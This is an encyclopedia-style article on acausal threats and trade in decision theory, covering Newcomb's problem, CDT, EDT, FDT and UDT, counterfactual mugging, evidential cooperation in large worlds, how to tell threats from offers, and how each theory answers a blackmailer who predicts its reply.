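# Acausal threats and decision theory

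## Choosing when others can predict the choice

An acausal threat is a policy of harming anyone the threatener predicts will not comply. It works only through the target's own reasoning about that policy, since the threatener sends no message and often has no causal contact with the target. In acausal trade, the cooperative counterpart, each party does what the other wants because each expects the other's choice to depend on its own. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Writers disagree about whether better reasoning protects an agent from acausal threats or exposes it to them.

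Much depends on which of four rules the target follows when it chooses: causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT), functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT). They agree about most everyday choices, where an act is linked to the rest of the world only through its effects. They disagree when the choice involves a predictor, a party that forecasts another's choice by simulation, proof or experience and acts on the forecast.

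### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as follows. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing, and has since gone away.

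| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Everyone in the debate wants the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Taking box A cannot empty box B, so she assigns the same probability p to box B being full whichever option she is considering. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of p. If she knows that she reasons this way, she should put p at about 1%, because the predictor can follow the same argument. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, so she takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

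EDT has a different rule: choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the probability changes with the option:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes one box and usually leaves with the million.

The argument works even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is true for any q above 50.05%. Because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000, even a moderately good judge of character could pose this kind of problem.

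### Playing against a twin

The same problem can arise without a predictor. Suppose two agents who reason in exactly the same way must each cooperate or defect, and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. These payoffs match the table above if the column for a full box is relabeled "the other agent cooperates". David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) describes the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

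A CDT agent defects. Her choice has no effect on the other room, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, since her cooperation is strong evidence that the twin will also cooperate, which benefits her.

FDT also leads to cooperation, but its reasoning looks more like CDT's. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including inside a predictor. She and her twin run the same procedure, so she considers only the outcomes in which both cooperate or both defect. She prefers mutual cooperation because it gets her the million.

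*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces the disagreement to what it means to change a policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. In the paper's example, twins have identical source code. CDT's answer follows if a change to one agent's policy is physical, altering how the code compiles on one machine, because the twin then carries on as before. If the change is instead logical, altering how that code compiles everywhere, the twin changes too, which gives FDT's answer. The paper adds that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code, so the case may be less far-fetched for such systems.

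An older argument for cooperating requires only that the players be rational, not that they be twins. In a 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reasoned that a valid argument must lead every rational thinker to the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players in a symmetric dilemma will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and each is better off if all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

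He also tested the argument on twenty friends. Each sent in one letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 apiece, two defectors earned $1 apiece, and a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Not all six cooperators had followed the argument. One had flipped a coin, and another said he did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

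Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed he was typical and predicted that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate, which was close to the actual count. He then worked out that defecting would earn him more against such a group, and defected. He had used his own inclinations to predict the others' choices, but he treated those choices as independent of his own when he decided. Hofstadter's argument requires clever people given the same letter to reliably reach the same answer. The game suggests that they do not, though a postal game among friends cannot show what ideally rational players would do.

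### Three ways a choice can bear on something else

Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain of what is on the other, even though neither calculator affects the other. A good predictor's model of an agent is similarly linked to the agent, because both work through the same problem. When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she therefore imagines a world in which the model two-boxed as well and box B is probably empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as they were for EDT. Errors in the model weaken the link without removing it, just as a small chance of a faulty circuit makes one display a slightly worse guide to the other.

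The calculators help to separate three relations that are easily confused. The first is causation, as when a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, so that a different display would lead to a different note. The second is shared computation, which links two calculators working on the same sum, however far apart they are. The third, mere statistical correlation, is weaker than either. Calculators in Paris and Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for a link that runs through a common computation. They count causal dependence as a special case, but the term does not cover coincidences such as matching colours.

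The theories differ in which relations between an act and the rest of the world they count. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act a by E[U | a], the expected utility given that a occurs, so every correlation with the act counts. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses E[U | do(a)], where "do" means setting the act by intervention, so that only the act's effects change. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses E[U | do(F = a)], where F is the output of the agent's decision procedure, so everything that depends on that output changes too.

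EDT and FDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion and the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who feels the craving already has this evidence and learns nothing more by smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the version of EDT that smokes for this reason also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

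FDT is also incomplete, because it requires an agent to reason about what would follow from a logical impossibility. A procedure that in fact outputs "cooperate" could no more have output "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have had a different sum. Researchers have reasonably good methods for discovering what causes what, but no comparable method for discovering which things in the world depend on a given computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The dependence is obvious for an exact twin but unclear for a stranger who reasons in a roughly similar style, and most of the interesting cases of acausal trade and threat involve strangers.

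### Counterfactual mugging

In all the cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the other party did. UDT also deals with agents who have already learned something, and its characteristic example is counterfactual mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) presented the case on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory took shape. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, Omega asks her for the $100. The agent has to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

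If she pays now, she loses $100 and gets nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov ruled out easy solutions by specifying that the agent will never meet Omega again and heard of the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a binding contract to pay. CDT and EDT agents refuse at this point, though both would have agreed to the deal if offered it before the toss, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes.

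Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, so it hands over the $100. Wei Dai (2009) first formulated the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a few months after Nesov's post. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input and must return an output. The world is a larger program, and the algorithm's output matters wherever that program runs the algorithm or anything logically equivalent to it. In the mugging, this happens in both branches of the coin toss. The algorithm itself answers Omega's request in one branch, and Omega's forecast reproduces the answer in the other. Returning "pay" costs $100 in the first branch and very probably brings in $10,000 in the second. The theory came to be called updateless because Dai's algorithm continues to take into account the branch that the coin has ruled out.

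A UDT agent still acts on evidence, but it judges its policy from the same standpoint whatever it observes. In Dai's second example, an algorithm has to state the probability of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of red balls remaining, which is exactly what ordinary updating recommends.

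FDT is similar to UDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent picks a whole policy and then looks up what that policy prescribes for its current situation.

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* soon noticed that the best policy then depends on the agent's initial beliefs. One of them invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly the people who would have refused Omega. If an agent starts out with probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, paying is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, which means p must be below about 33%. Others replied that an agent who is face to face with Omega has little reason to worry about No-mega. But that reply counts some observations and not others, and UDT alone does not settle which should count.

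### Winning and being rational

Both sides agree that one-boxers get richer. They disagree about whether this shows that one-boxing is rational, or only that Newcomb's predictor rewards a disposition. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), defended two-boxing because the million is either there or not, and "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". On this view the predictor gives better options to people who are going to choose badly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent who can see the million in box B still leaves the $1,000 behind, and Schwarz thinks that is plainly irrational, however well such people tend to do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking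 one box. They call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they report finding no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they concede that they cannot define fairness precisely. In a game that penalises anyone who acts as an FDT agent would, the outcome seems to depend only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent always loses. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

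A CDT agent who hears of the game early enough will bind herself to one-box, because doing so before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box. Both camps therefore agree on which disposition is best to have before the prediction. They disagree only about what an agent should do if the predictor has already made the forecast and she has not bound herself, which is also the position of someone who opens a blackmailer's letter.

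## Trade and threats between parties that never meet

The partners in an acausal trade cannot reward or punish each other afterwards. Fox, the main contributor to LessWrong's reference article on the subject, points out that, unlike Hofstadter's superrational players, they need not resemble each other. They may differ in design and goals, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, live too far apart for light to pass between them. In an example adapted from Fox, Alice mostly wants time and Bob mostly wants space, but space is plentiful where Alice lives and time is plentiful where Bob lives. Each controls resources that the other values more. A favour reduces the giver's utility by 1 unit and increases the recipient's by 5.

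Alice has to judge how likely it is that anyone like Bob exists. Fox suggests that a superintelligence would expect others to exist, since intelligence helps with almost any goal. Alice also needs at least a rough idea of what Bob wants. Then she has to work out how he decides, and in particular whether his decision to help depends on hers.

Let a be the probability that Bob helps Alice if she helps him, and b the probability that he helps her if she does not. Helping is worth 5a − 1 to her and not helping is worth 5b, so she should help if a − b is more than 1/5. If a is 50% and b is 20%, helping is worth 1.5 and not helping is worth 1, so she should help. If a is 90% and b is 80%, helping is worth 3.5 and not helping is worth 4, so she should keep her resources, even though Bob is much more likely to help her than in the first case. A CDT agent treats a and b as equal for anyone her actions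 can't affect, so she never trades this way. EDT, FDT and UDT agents will trade if they think the other party's choice depends strongly enough on their own.

These figures assume that Bob exists. If Alice assigns probability p to his existence, she should help only if p × (a − b) exceeds 1/5. With the first pair of numbers, p must be above two thirds.

Bob has the same doubts about Alice, so he is less forthcoming too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes two kinds of agent who divide their resources between their own goals and each other's. As each kind becomes less sure of the other, it expects less help and gives less. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, halving that confidence leaves roughly a quarter of the gains from trade. The gains shrink more slowly if utility grows logarithmically.

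Fox argues that Alice can't count on Bob's help and then back out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor would have foreseen it. This is the one-boxer's argument again, and it won't persuade a committed two-boxer here either. Trade also requires the weaker party to have something the stronger one values enough to trade for, and both must care about what happens in places they can never visit. Fox thinks such concern is common, since people care about the suffering of strangers abroad and even of people long dead.

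### Unequal partners

Alice and Bob faced mirror-image choices, so it was clear what it would mean for Bob to do the same as Alice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers agents whose options differ. ECL (evidential cooperation in large worlds) is the proposal that agents in a very large universe should cooperate with similar agents elsewhere. He suggests that each agent look for a joint plan that every party would expect to gain from following. The plan may give them different tasks, but the decision to follow such plans is the same for all of them.

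In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can give Alice only as much as he pays. Each thinks that following a plan to exchange money makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain only if the plan has Bob send more than $2, and Bob expects to gain only if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden proposes $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

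He derives a general condition for cases where at least one side can adjust how much it gives. A deal is possible if the product of four numbers is above 1: each side's perceived influence over the other, and each side's leverage, meaning the benefit it can provide for each unit it gives up. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. Because only Alice has fivefold leverage, each side needs an influence of about 45 percentage points, compared with 20 when both had fivefold leverage.

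Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers. Alice wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while Bob wants staples and can make either equally easily. If each has an influence of 10 percentage points over the other's choice, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far below the 1 needed for trade. Finnveden points out that the calculation changes if the universe contains huge numbers of agents like each of them. Alice's decision then also influences the other paperclip makers, and most of what is lost by helping Bob's kind is the paperclips they give up too. The result therefore depends on her influence over Bob's kind relative to her influence over her own. If she has 10 points of influence over his kind and 20 over her own, and the same holds for Bob in reverse, the product becomes 6 × (0.1/0.2)² = 1.5, and they can trade.

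With that sixfold leverage, the deal fails if the ratio is below about 0.41. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others. If he is right, many of these trades would fail.

### Where the prediction comes from

Bob could predict what Alice will do by simulating her, which means running a model of her, or by proving it from her source code without running it. Both methods need detailed knowledge, which parties who have never met usually lack. Fox thinks much vaguer knowledge could be enough. Bob might know only that Alice is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal, and ask which decision procedure would serve that goal best. This relies on capable reasoners reaching the same answer, and Hofstadter's twenty friends did not reach the same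 answer.

Rough similarity is the easiest basis for prediction, because an agent can use her own reasoning as a sample of how others reason. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* distinguishes cooperation based on this similarity from trade. In trade, Alice helps because Bob will help in return, often after each has simulated the other. With direct correlation, her decision to help is evidence that similar agents have decided the same way.

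A commenter on that page doubted that the two are separate. Alice may resemble Bob in every respect except that she is reasoning about their resemblance and he is not, and that difference could break the correlation. To rule this out, she has to think about how Bob is reasoning, which means modelling him after all.

Poor prediction makes trade less attractive. Suppose Bob predicts Alice's choice with accuracy q and helps whenever he expects her to help. By helping, she raises her chance of being helped from 1 − q to q. The difference, 2q − 1, is above 1/5 only if q is above 60%, which is a higher accuracy than Newcomb's problem requires. The threshold rises to 90% if Alice thinks there is only a 25% chance that Bob exists. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that EDT agents would use some resources to learn whether their correlation is high enough for a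 deal, as long as the amount is small and the evidence could change their minds.

### From favours to threats

A threat replaces the favour with a harm. Suppose a threatener wants her target to do something that would lower his payoff by 1, and her policy is to inflict a harm of 5 on anyone she predicts will refuse. Taking her policy as given, he does better to give in if that lowers the probability of harm by more than 1/5. The numbers are the same as Alice's, and *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, also gives extortion the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

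Both traders give something up every time a trade succeeds, whereas a threatener may give up almost nothing unless the threat fails. In *The Blackmail Equation*, an account of a model by Yudkowsky, a stranger credibly commits to revealing a countess's affair unless she pays. She pays, so he avoids the loss he would suffer by revealing it.

For a threat to work without contact, the threatener must gain from compliance, be able to do the harm, be able to predict the target, and be bound to carry out the threat. The target must model the threatener, and his choice must depend on what he concludes about her.

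A threatener who gains nothing from compliance may still be cruel, but she has no reason to make the harm depend on what her target does. Distance also limits how she can harm him. If light cannot travel from her to the target, she cannot affect him directly. She can only harm something in her own region that he cares about, such as other people or a copy of him, and if he is indifferent to those, he has nothing to fear. A threatener who comes into existence later in the target's own world might be able to reach him directly.

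Without prediction, the threatener cannot make the harm depend on the target's choice. She has to harm everyone or no one, so giving in does not protect him. If she predicts with accuracy q, giving in lowers his chance of harm from q to 1 − q, so the 60% threshold applies to threats as well. Her mistakes also hurt her, because she uses resources to punish some people who would have complied and fails to punish some who refuse.

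The threatener must also be committed to carrying out her threat, since harming a target who has refused usually leaves her worse off. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threatener who follows CDT may be unable to make this commitment, and targets might then ignore her. Ordinary extortionists can show that they are serious by carrying out part of the threat. A threatener who has no contact with the target can't do this, so the target has to infer her resolve from what he knows about agents like her.

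Unlike the target of ordinary blackmail, the target of an acausal threat receives no message, so he has to work out for himself who is threatening him and what she wants. If he has never thought of the threatener, or cannot model her, his behaviour cannot depend on her policy, and she gains nothing by targeting him. Thinking of many threateners at once may also protect him, because he cannot satisfy them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively concludes that such "threat auctions" work badly for threateners because they make a general policy of refusal more attractive to the target. If he understands the threatener perfectly but would refuse anyway, and she foresees this, she has no reason to adopt a policy of threatening him unless she has already committed herself to it.

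Similarity between agents makes trade easier but may discourage threats. An agent who decides to threaten others gets evidence that similar agents also make threats, possibly against her. The same essay describes this as a potentially strong reason not to extort anyone, unless the agent is confident that she will always be the one making threats.

### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who wants to accept trades and refuse threats can't tell them apart by the payoffs alone. Philosophers usually compare the proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened without it. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes a buyer whose life will be incomplete without the seller's first edition of *On Liberty*. The seller can ask a high price without threatening the buyer, because the buyer would not otherwise have had the book.

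Kiener, in *Coercion*, considers Nozick's 1969 article on coercion still the most important modern work on the topic. Nozick distinguished two baselines for judging a proposal, the course of events people would normally expect and the course morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

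What normally happens can also be a poor guide. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) uses this case to introduce Harry Frankfurt's alternative, a "subtraction baseline" that leaves out the proposer's own contribution. Other philosophers think offers can also be coercive. Kiener cites Zimmerman's view that an offer of badly paid work is coercive if the employer is also preventing the worker from finding a job elsewhere. Most of these accounts draw on shared customs or morality, which parties who have never met may lack.

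Stuart Armstrong wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. In *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), he hoped to distinguish threats from offers without relying on a baseline, but could not. One commenter, Richard Kennaway, thought the baseline was obviously how things stood before the negotiation. He argued that a blackmailer takes that option away, while a shopkeeper adds a new one. Armstrong replied that people with a long shared history rarely agree on the starting point. He compared paying taxes so that the police protect a shop with paying taxes so that the police don't smash it up. In his view, paying and not paying lead to the same futures in both cases, and only the assumed starting point differs. Vladimir Nesov added that a house may already lie in the path of a landslide when the negotiation begins. He asked what distinguishes the landslide from an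 opponent's decision procedure, which may also be about to make things worse.

*Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by its payoffs. The extorter does best if the victim surrenders, the victim prefers the default to surrendering, and carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. Threatening to walk away from a negotiation is not extortion, because walking away only restores the default. But the parties may disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be a world in which countries could station missiles with their allies, as the United States had done in Turkey.

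Oscar Cunningham, another commenter on Armstrong's post, treated blackmail and trade as the same problem of dividing a gain. If a seller values an object at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, they have £991 to share. Destroying letters that would embarrass two people also produces a gain for both. Demanding money to destroy them seems like blackmail because destroying them for free is an obvious way to divide that gain. Nesov welcomed a similar proposal based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. On that view, people call a demand blackmail when they feel they should reject the split. This explains how people use the word, but strangers would still have to find the same fair split without talking.

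In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested a different test, under which a threat is an act that the threatener would not do if the target could not respond. For example, if the blackmailer would lose something by publishing the letters, he would not bother to threaten a person who ignored such threats. This test suits acausal threats well, because a predictable target mainly needs to know whether refusing would discourage the threat. Although it does not defend the slave owner morally, the test counts his proposal as an offer, because he would beat the slave anyway and refusing would not prevent it.

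Some demands are harder to classify as threats or offers. Suppose a bystander asks for $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. His demand is a threat if he would have rescued the child with no prospect of payment, and an offer if he would have walked past. Agents can therefore gain by becoming callous before they deal with anyone who applies this test. One could ask whether the bystander would have become callous if nobody could respond to his demands, but his history may be impossible to reconstruct.

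Another difficult case in *Extortion and trade negotiations* involves a photographer who sells a couple the pictures that reveal their affair. They may have walked into a shot of something else, which he is charging a fee to suppress. But suppose only photographers who happen to work near popular meeting places earn enough to stay in business. Each might take the same pictures whether or not a particular couple could pay, but they are all there because couples do pay. Under the test, the trade as a whole then counts as extortion even though no individual photographer's sale does.

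In Armstrong's own counterexample, a seller owns an object that can save a civilisation and commits to refusing any price below 99.9% of the civilisation's value. The seller would not have made this commitment if the buyer could not respond, so it counts as a threat under the test, even though the buyer gains slightly from the sale. Yudkowsky called this a problem of dividing the gains from trade, and left open whether it would be the same problem as blackmail in a finished theory. Hard bargaining can also work entirely through rewards. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) describe "non-coercive extortion", in which a player or an outsider profits by committing to pay others if certain outcomes occur.

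The baseline problem also appears in Treutlein's formal model, which needs a "disagreement point", the outcome if the parties reach no compromise. Because the parties never negotiate, it is unclear what that outcome should be. It could be what happens when each party pursues its own goals, or it could be the "threat point", where each chooses the fallback that most improves its bargaining position. A compromise based on the threat point can leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter when nobody makes an explicit threat, but he allows that it might, because agents who imagine how a bargain would go may also imagine the threats that would shape it.

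## How the main decision theories answer a blackmailer who predicts them

In the blackmail cases that decision theorists discuss most, the target receives a message, but the blackmailer predicts his reply before deciding whether to send it. These cases are easier to analyse than a threat without any contact, but CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT already disagree about them.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends him a letter explaining the situation, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

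Suppose the letter has arrived. A CDT agent compares the effects of paying, which costs him $1,000, and refusing, which costs him $1,000,000, so he pays. An EDT agent asks which act would be better news, given that the program is already running. He gets the same two figures and also pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so she targets both agents. Before she made her prediction, either agent would have paid to bind himself to refuse.

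An FDT agent compares the possible outputs of his decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" when a letter arrives, the blackmailer foresees this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresees that too and never starts the program, so he gets no letter and loses nothing. He therefore refuses. A UDT agent also refuses, because refusing was the best policy before any letter arrived.

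Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the FDT agent does take the letter into account. He uses it to work out which output he is choosing, since his procedure can respond differently depending on whether a letter has come. But he does not hold the letter's arrival fixed while he imagines different replies, because the blackmailer decided whether to send it by predicting his reply.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

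Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. With probability e, she wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse is going to pay. A person who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A person who would refuse gets it with probability e and then loses $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy if

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000, which means e < 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. At that rate, an FDT agent refuses even after he receives the letter, when he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that he is about to lose $1,000,000. They add that he would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This seems to be a misprint for 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average. At 0.011% it would cost only $110, and he would still refuse.

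The same reasoning works for any demand d and damage D. If payers get the letter with probability a and refusers with probability b, paying costs a × d on average and refusing costs b × D, so refusing is better if b/a is less than d/D. In this example, refusing is better only if the blackmailer sends letters to payers more than 1,000 times as often as to refusers. Because the payment is so small compared with the damage, refusing blackmail requires a far better predictor than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor slightly better than chance was enough.

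FDT agents can still be blackmailed. If the blackmailer's error rate is 1% and the damage is $1,000,000, an FDT agent will meet any demand up to $10,000. The agent also needs a good estimate of the error rate, since in the original example it should refuse at 0.05% and pay at 0.2%. A real target would rarely know the error rate that precisely.

### Refusing when the harm is certain

Critics of FDT concentrate on the rare target who would refuse to pay but gets the letter anyway. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible. The target is certain that he will never face a similar situation, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." People who refuse may seldom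 get such letters, but this target already has one.

A commenter called James objected that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the formula above, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the error rate is below one in a million. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that a blackmailer could be that reliable. Schwarz's objection to FDT therefore still holds, but for far fewer blackmailers than it first seems to.

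Defenders of FDT reply that refusers do better on average, because blackmailers leave most of them alone. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents by this measure. He would rather compare how agents do in a given situation, however they got there. Once blackmailed, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. He admits he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

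Another reply, by a LessWrong user called dxu, is that a person who seems to be holding the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast. If he refuses, he is probably hypothetical, and his refusal protects the real person. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's reply is more convincing if the blackmailer simulates her target in detail, but she might not need to, because his nervous manner might be enough to predict him.

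A policy's average payoff also depends on which other predictors exist. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game, so the original two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and the original one-boxers with $1,000. A reader replied that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, whereas demons who punish it are rare. The equivalent for blackmail would be a stranger who rewards people for being willing to pay blackmailers, and such strangers are presumably much rarer than blackmailers.

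William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a more extreme case. The last person in the universe must choose between two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs $100. The Left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take Right. She would have left the box empty if she had predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking Left, because someone who would take Left almost always finds it empty and saves $100.

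This violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Refusing a blackmailer whose program is already running violates it too.

In a comment on the essay, the researcher Abram Demski defended taking Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left kills once in a trillion trillion times, so Left is the better policy unless dying this way is worse than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who made a good bet at excellent odds and lost. In his view, a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and agents should choose by the probabilities in that account. MacAskill does not find this standard compelling. The two sides agree about what will happen if the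 person takes Left but disagree about whether to judge the choice by the probabilities before or after he sees the bomb.

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill had not said what the simulated person saw. If they saw an empty Left box, finding a bomb there proves that the predictor made a mistake, and a UDT agent takes Right like everyone else. The essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) specifies that the predictor asked what the person would do on seeing a bomb.

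### Being a refuser without choosing to refuse

The critics want agents to be hard to blackmail, but they think an agent can become a refuser without accepting that refusing is rational. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A CDT agent who values defying a blackmailer at more than $999,000 will refuse in Mechanical Blackmail, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with his strategy for achieving them. Schwarz's agent also refuses however inaccurate the blackmailer is, whereas an FDT agent would pay if the inaccuracy made refusing too expensive.

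MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, which he calls global CDT. On this view, paying is the right act once the letter has arrived, but the right disposition is to refuse, so an agent with the right disposition will sometimes act irrationally.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* comes close to this position. The essay suggests committing now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who keeps this commitment behaves like an FDT agent but doesn't have to claim that it is rational to burn to death for the sake of $100.

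A blackmailer cares only about what her target will do, so these views differ in practice only if the target cannot maintain his disposition to refuse. If he would reconsider once the letter arrived and then follow causal decision theory (CDT), he would pay, and a good predictor would know it.

An agent may also be too late to commit to refusing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a wealthy AI system and a researcher who has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the system will pay. Before she decides, the system can rewrite itself to refuse.

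A CDT system turns down the rewrite. The researcher is predicting its behaviour from the old code, so nothing it does now can affect her prediction. If she concludes that the system will pay, she will release the virus whether or not the system is rewritten, and paying will then save it $50 million. If it is certain of this, it will even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. FDT and UDT systems reason that the copy in the researcher's hands will reach the same conclusion they do. They therefore decide to refuse, and because she foresees this, she does not release the virus.

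Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent can resist this kind of blackmail only if it chooses whole policies instead of single acts and treats every copy of its reasoning as giving the same answer. A version of CDT that chooses policies would refuse in Mechanical Blackmail but would still give in to the researcher. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that people can mostly ignore this problem, because nobody has been modelling their past selves in enough detail. The designers of an AI system cannot be so sure, since anyone with an old copy of its code could model its past self in that much detail.

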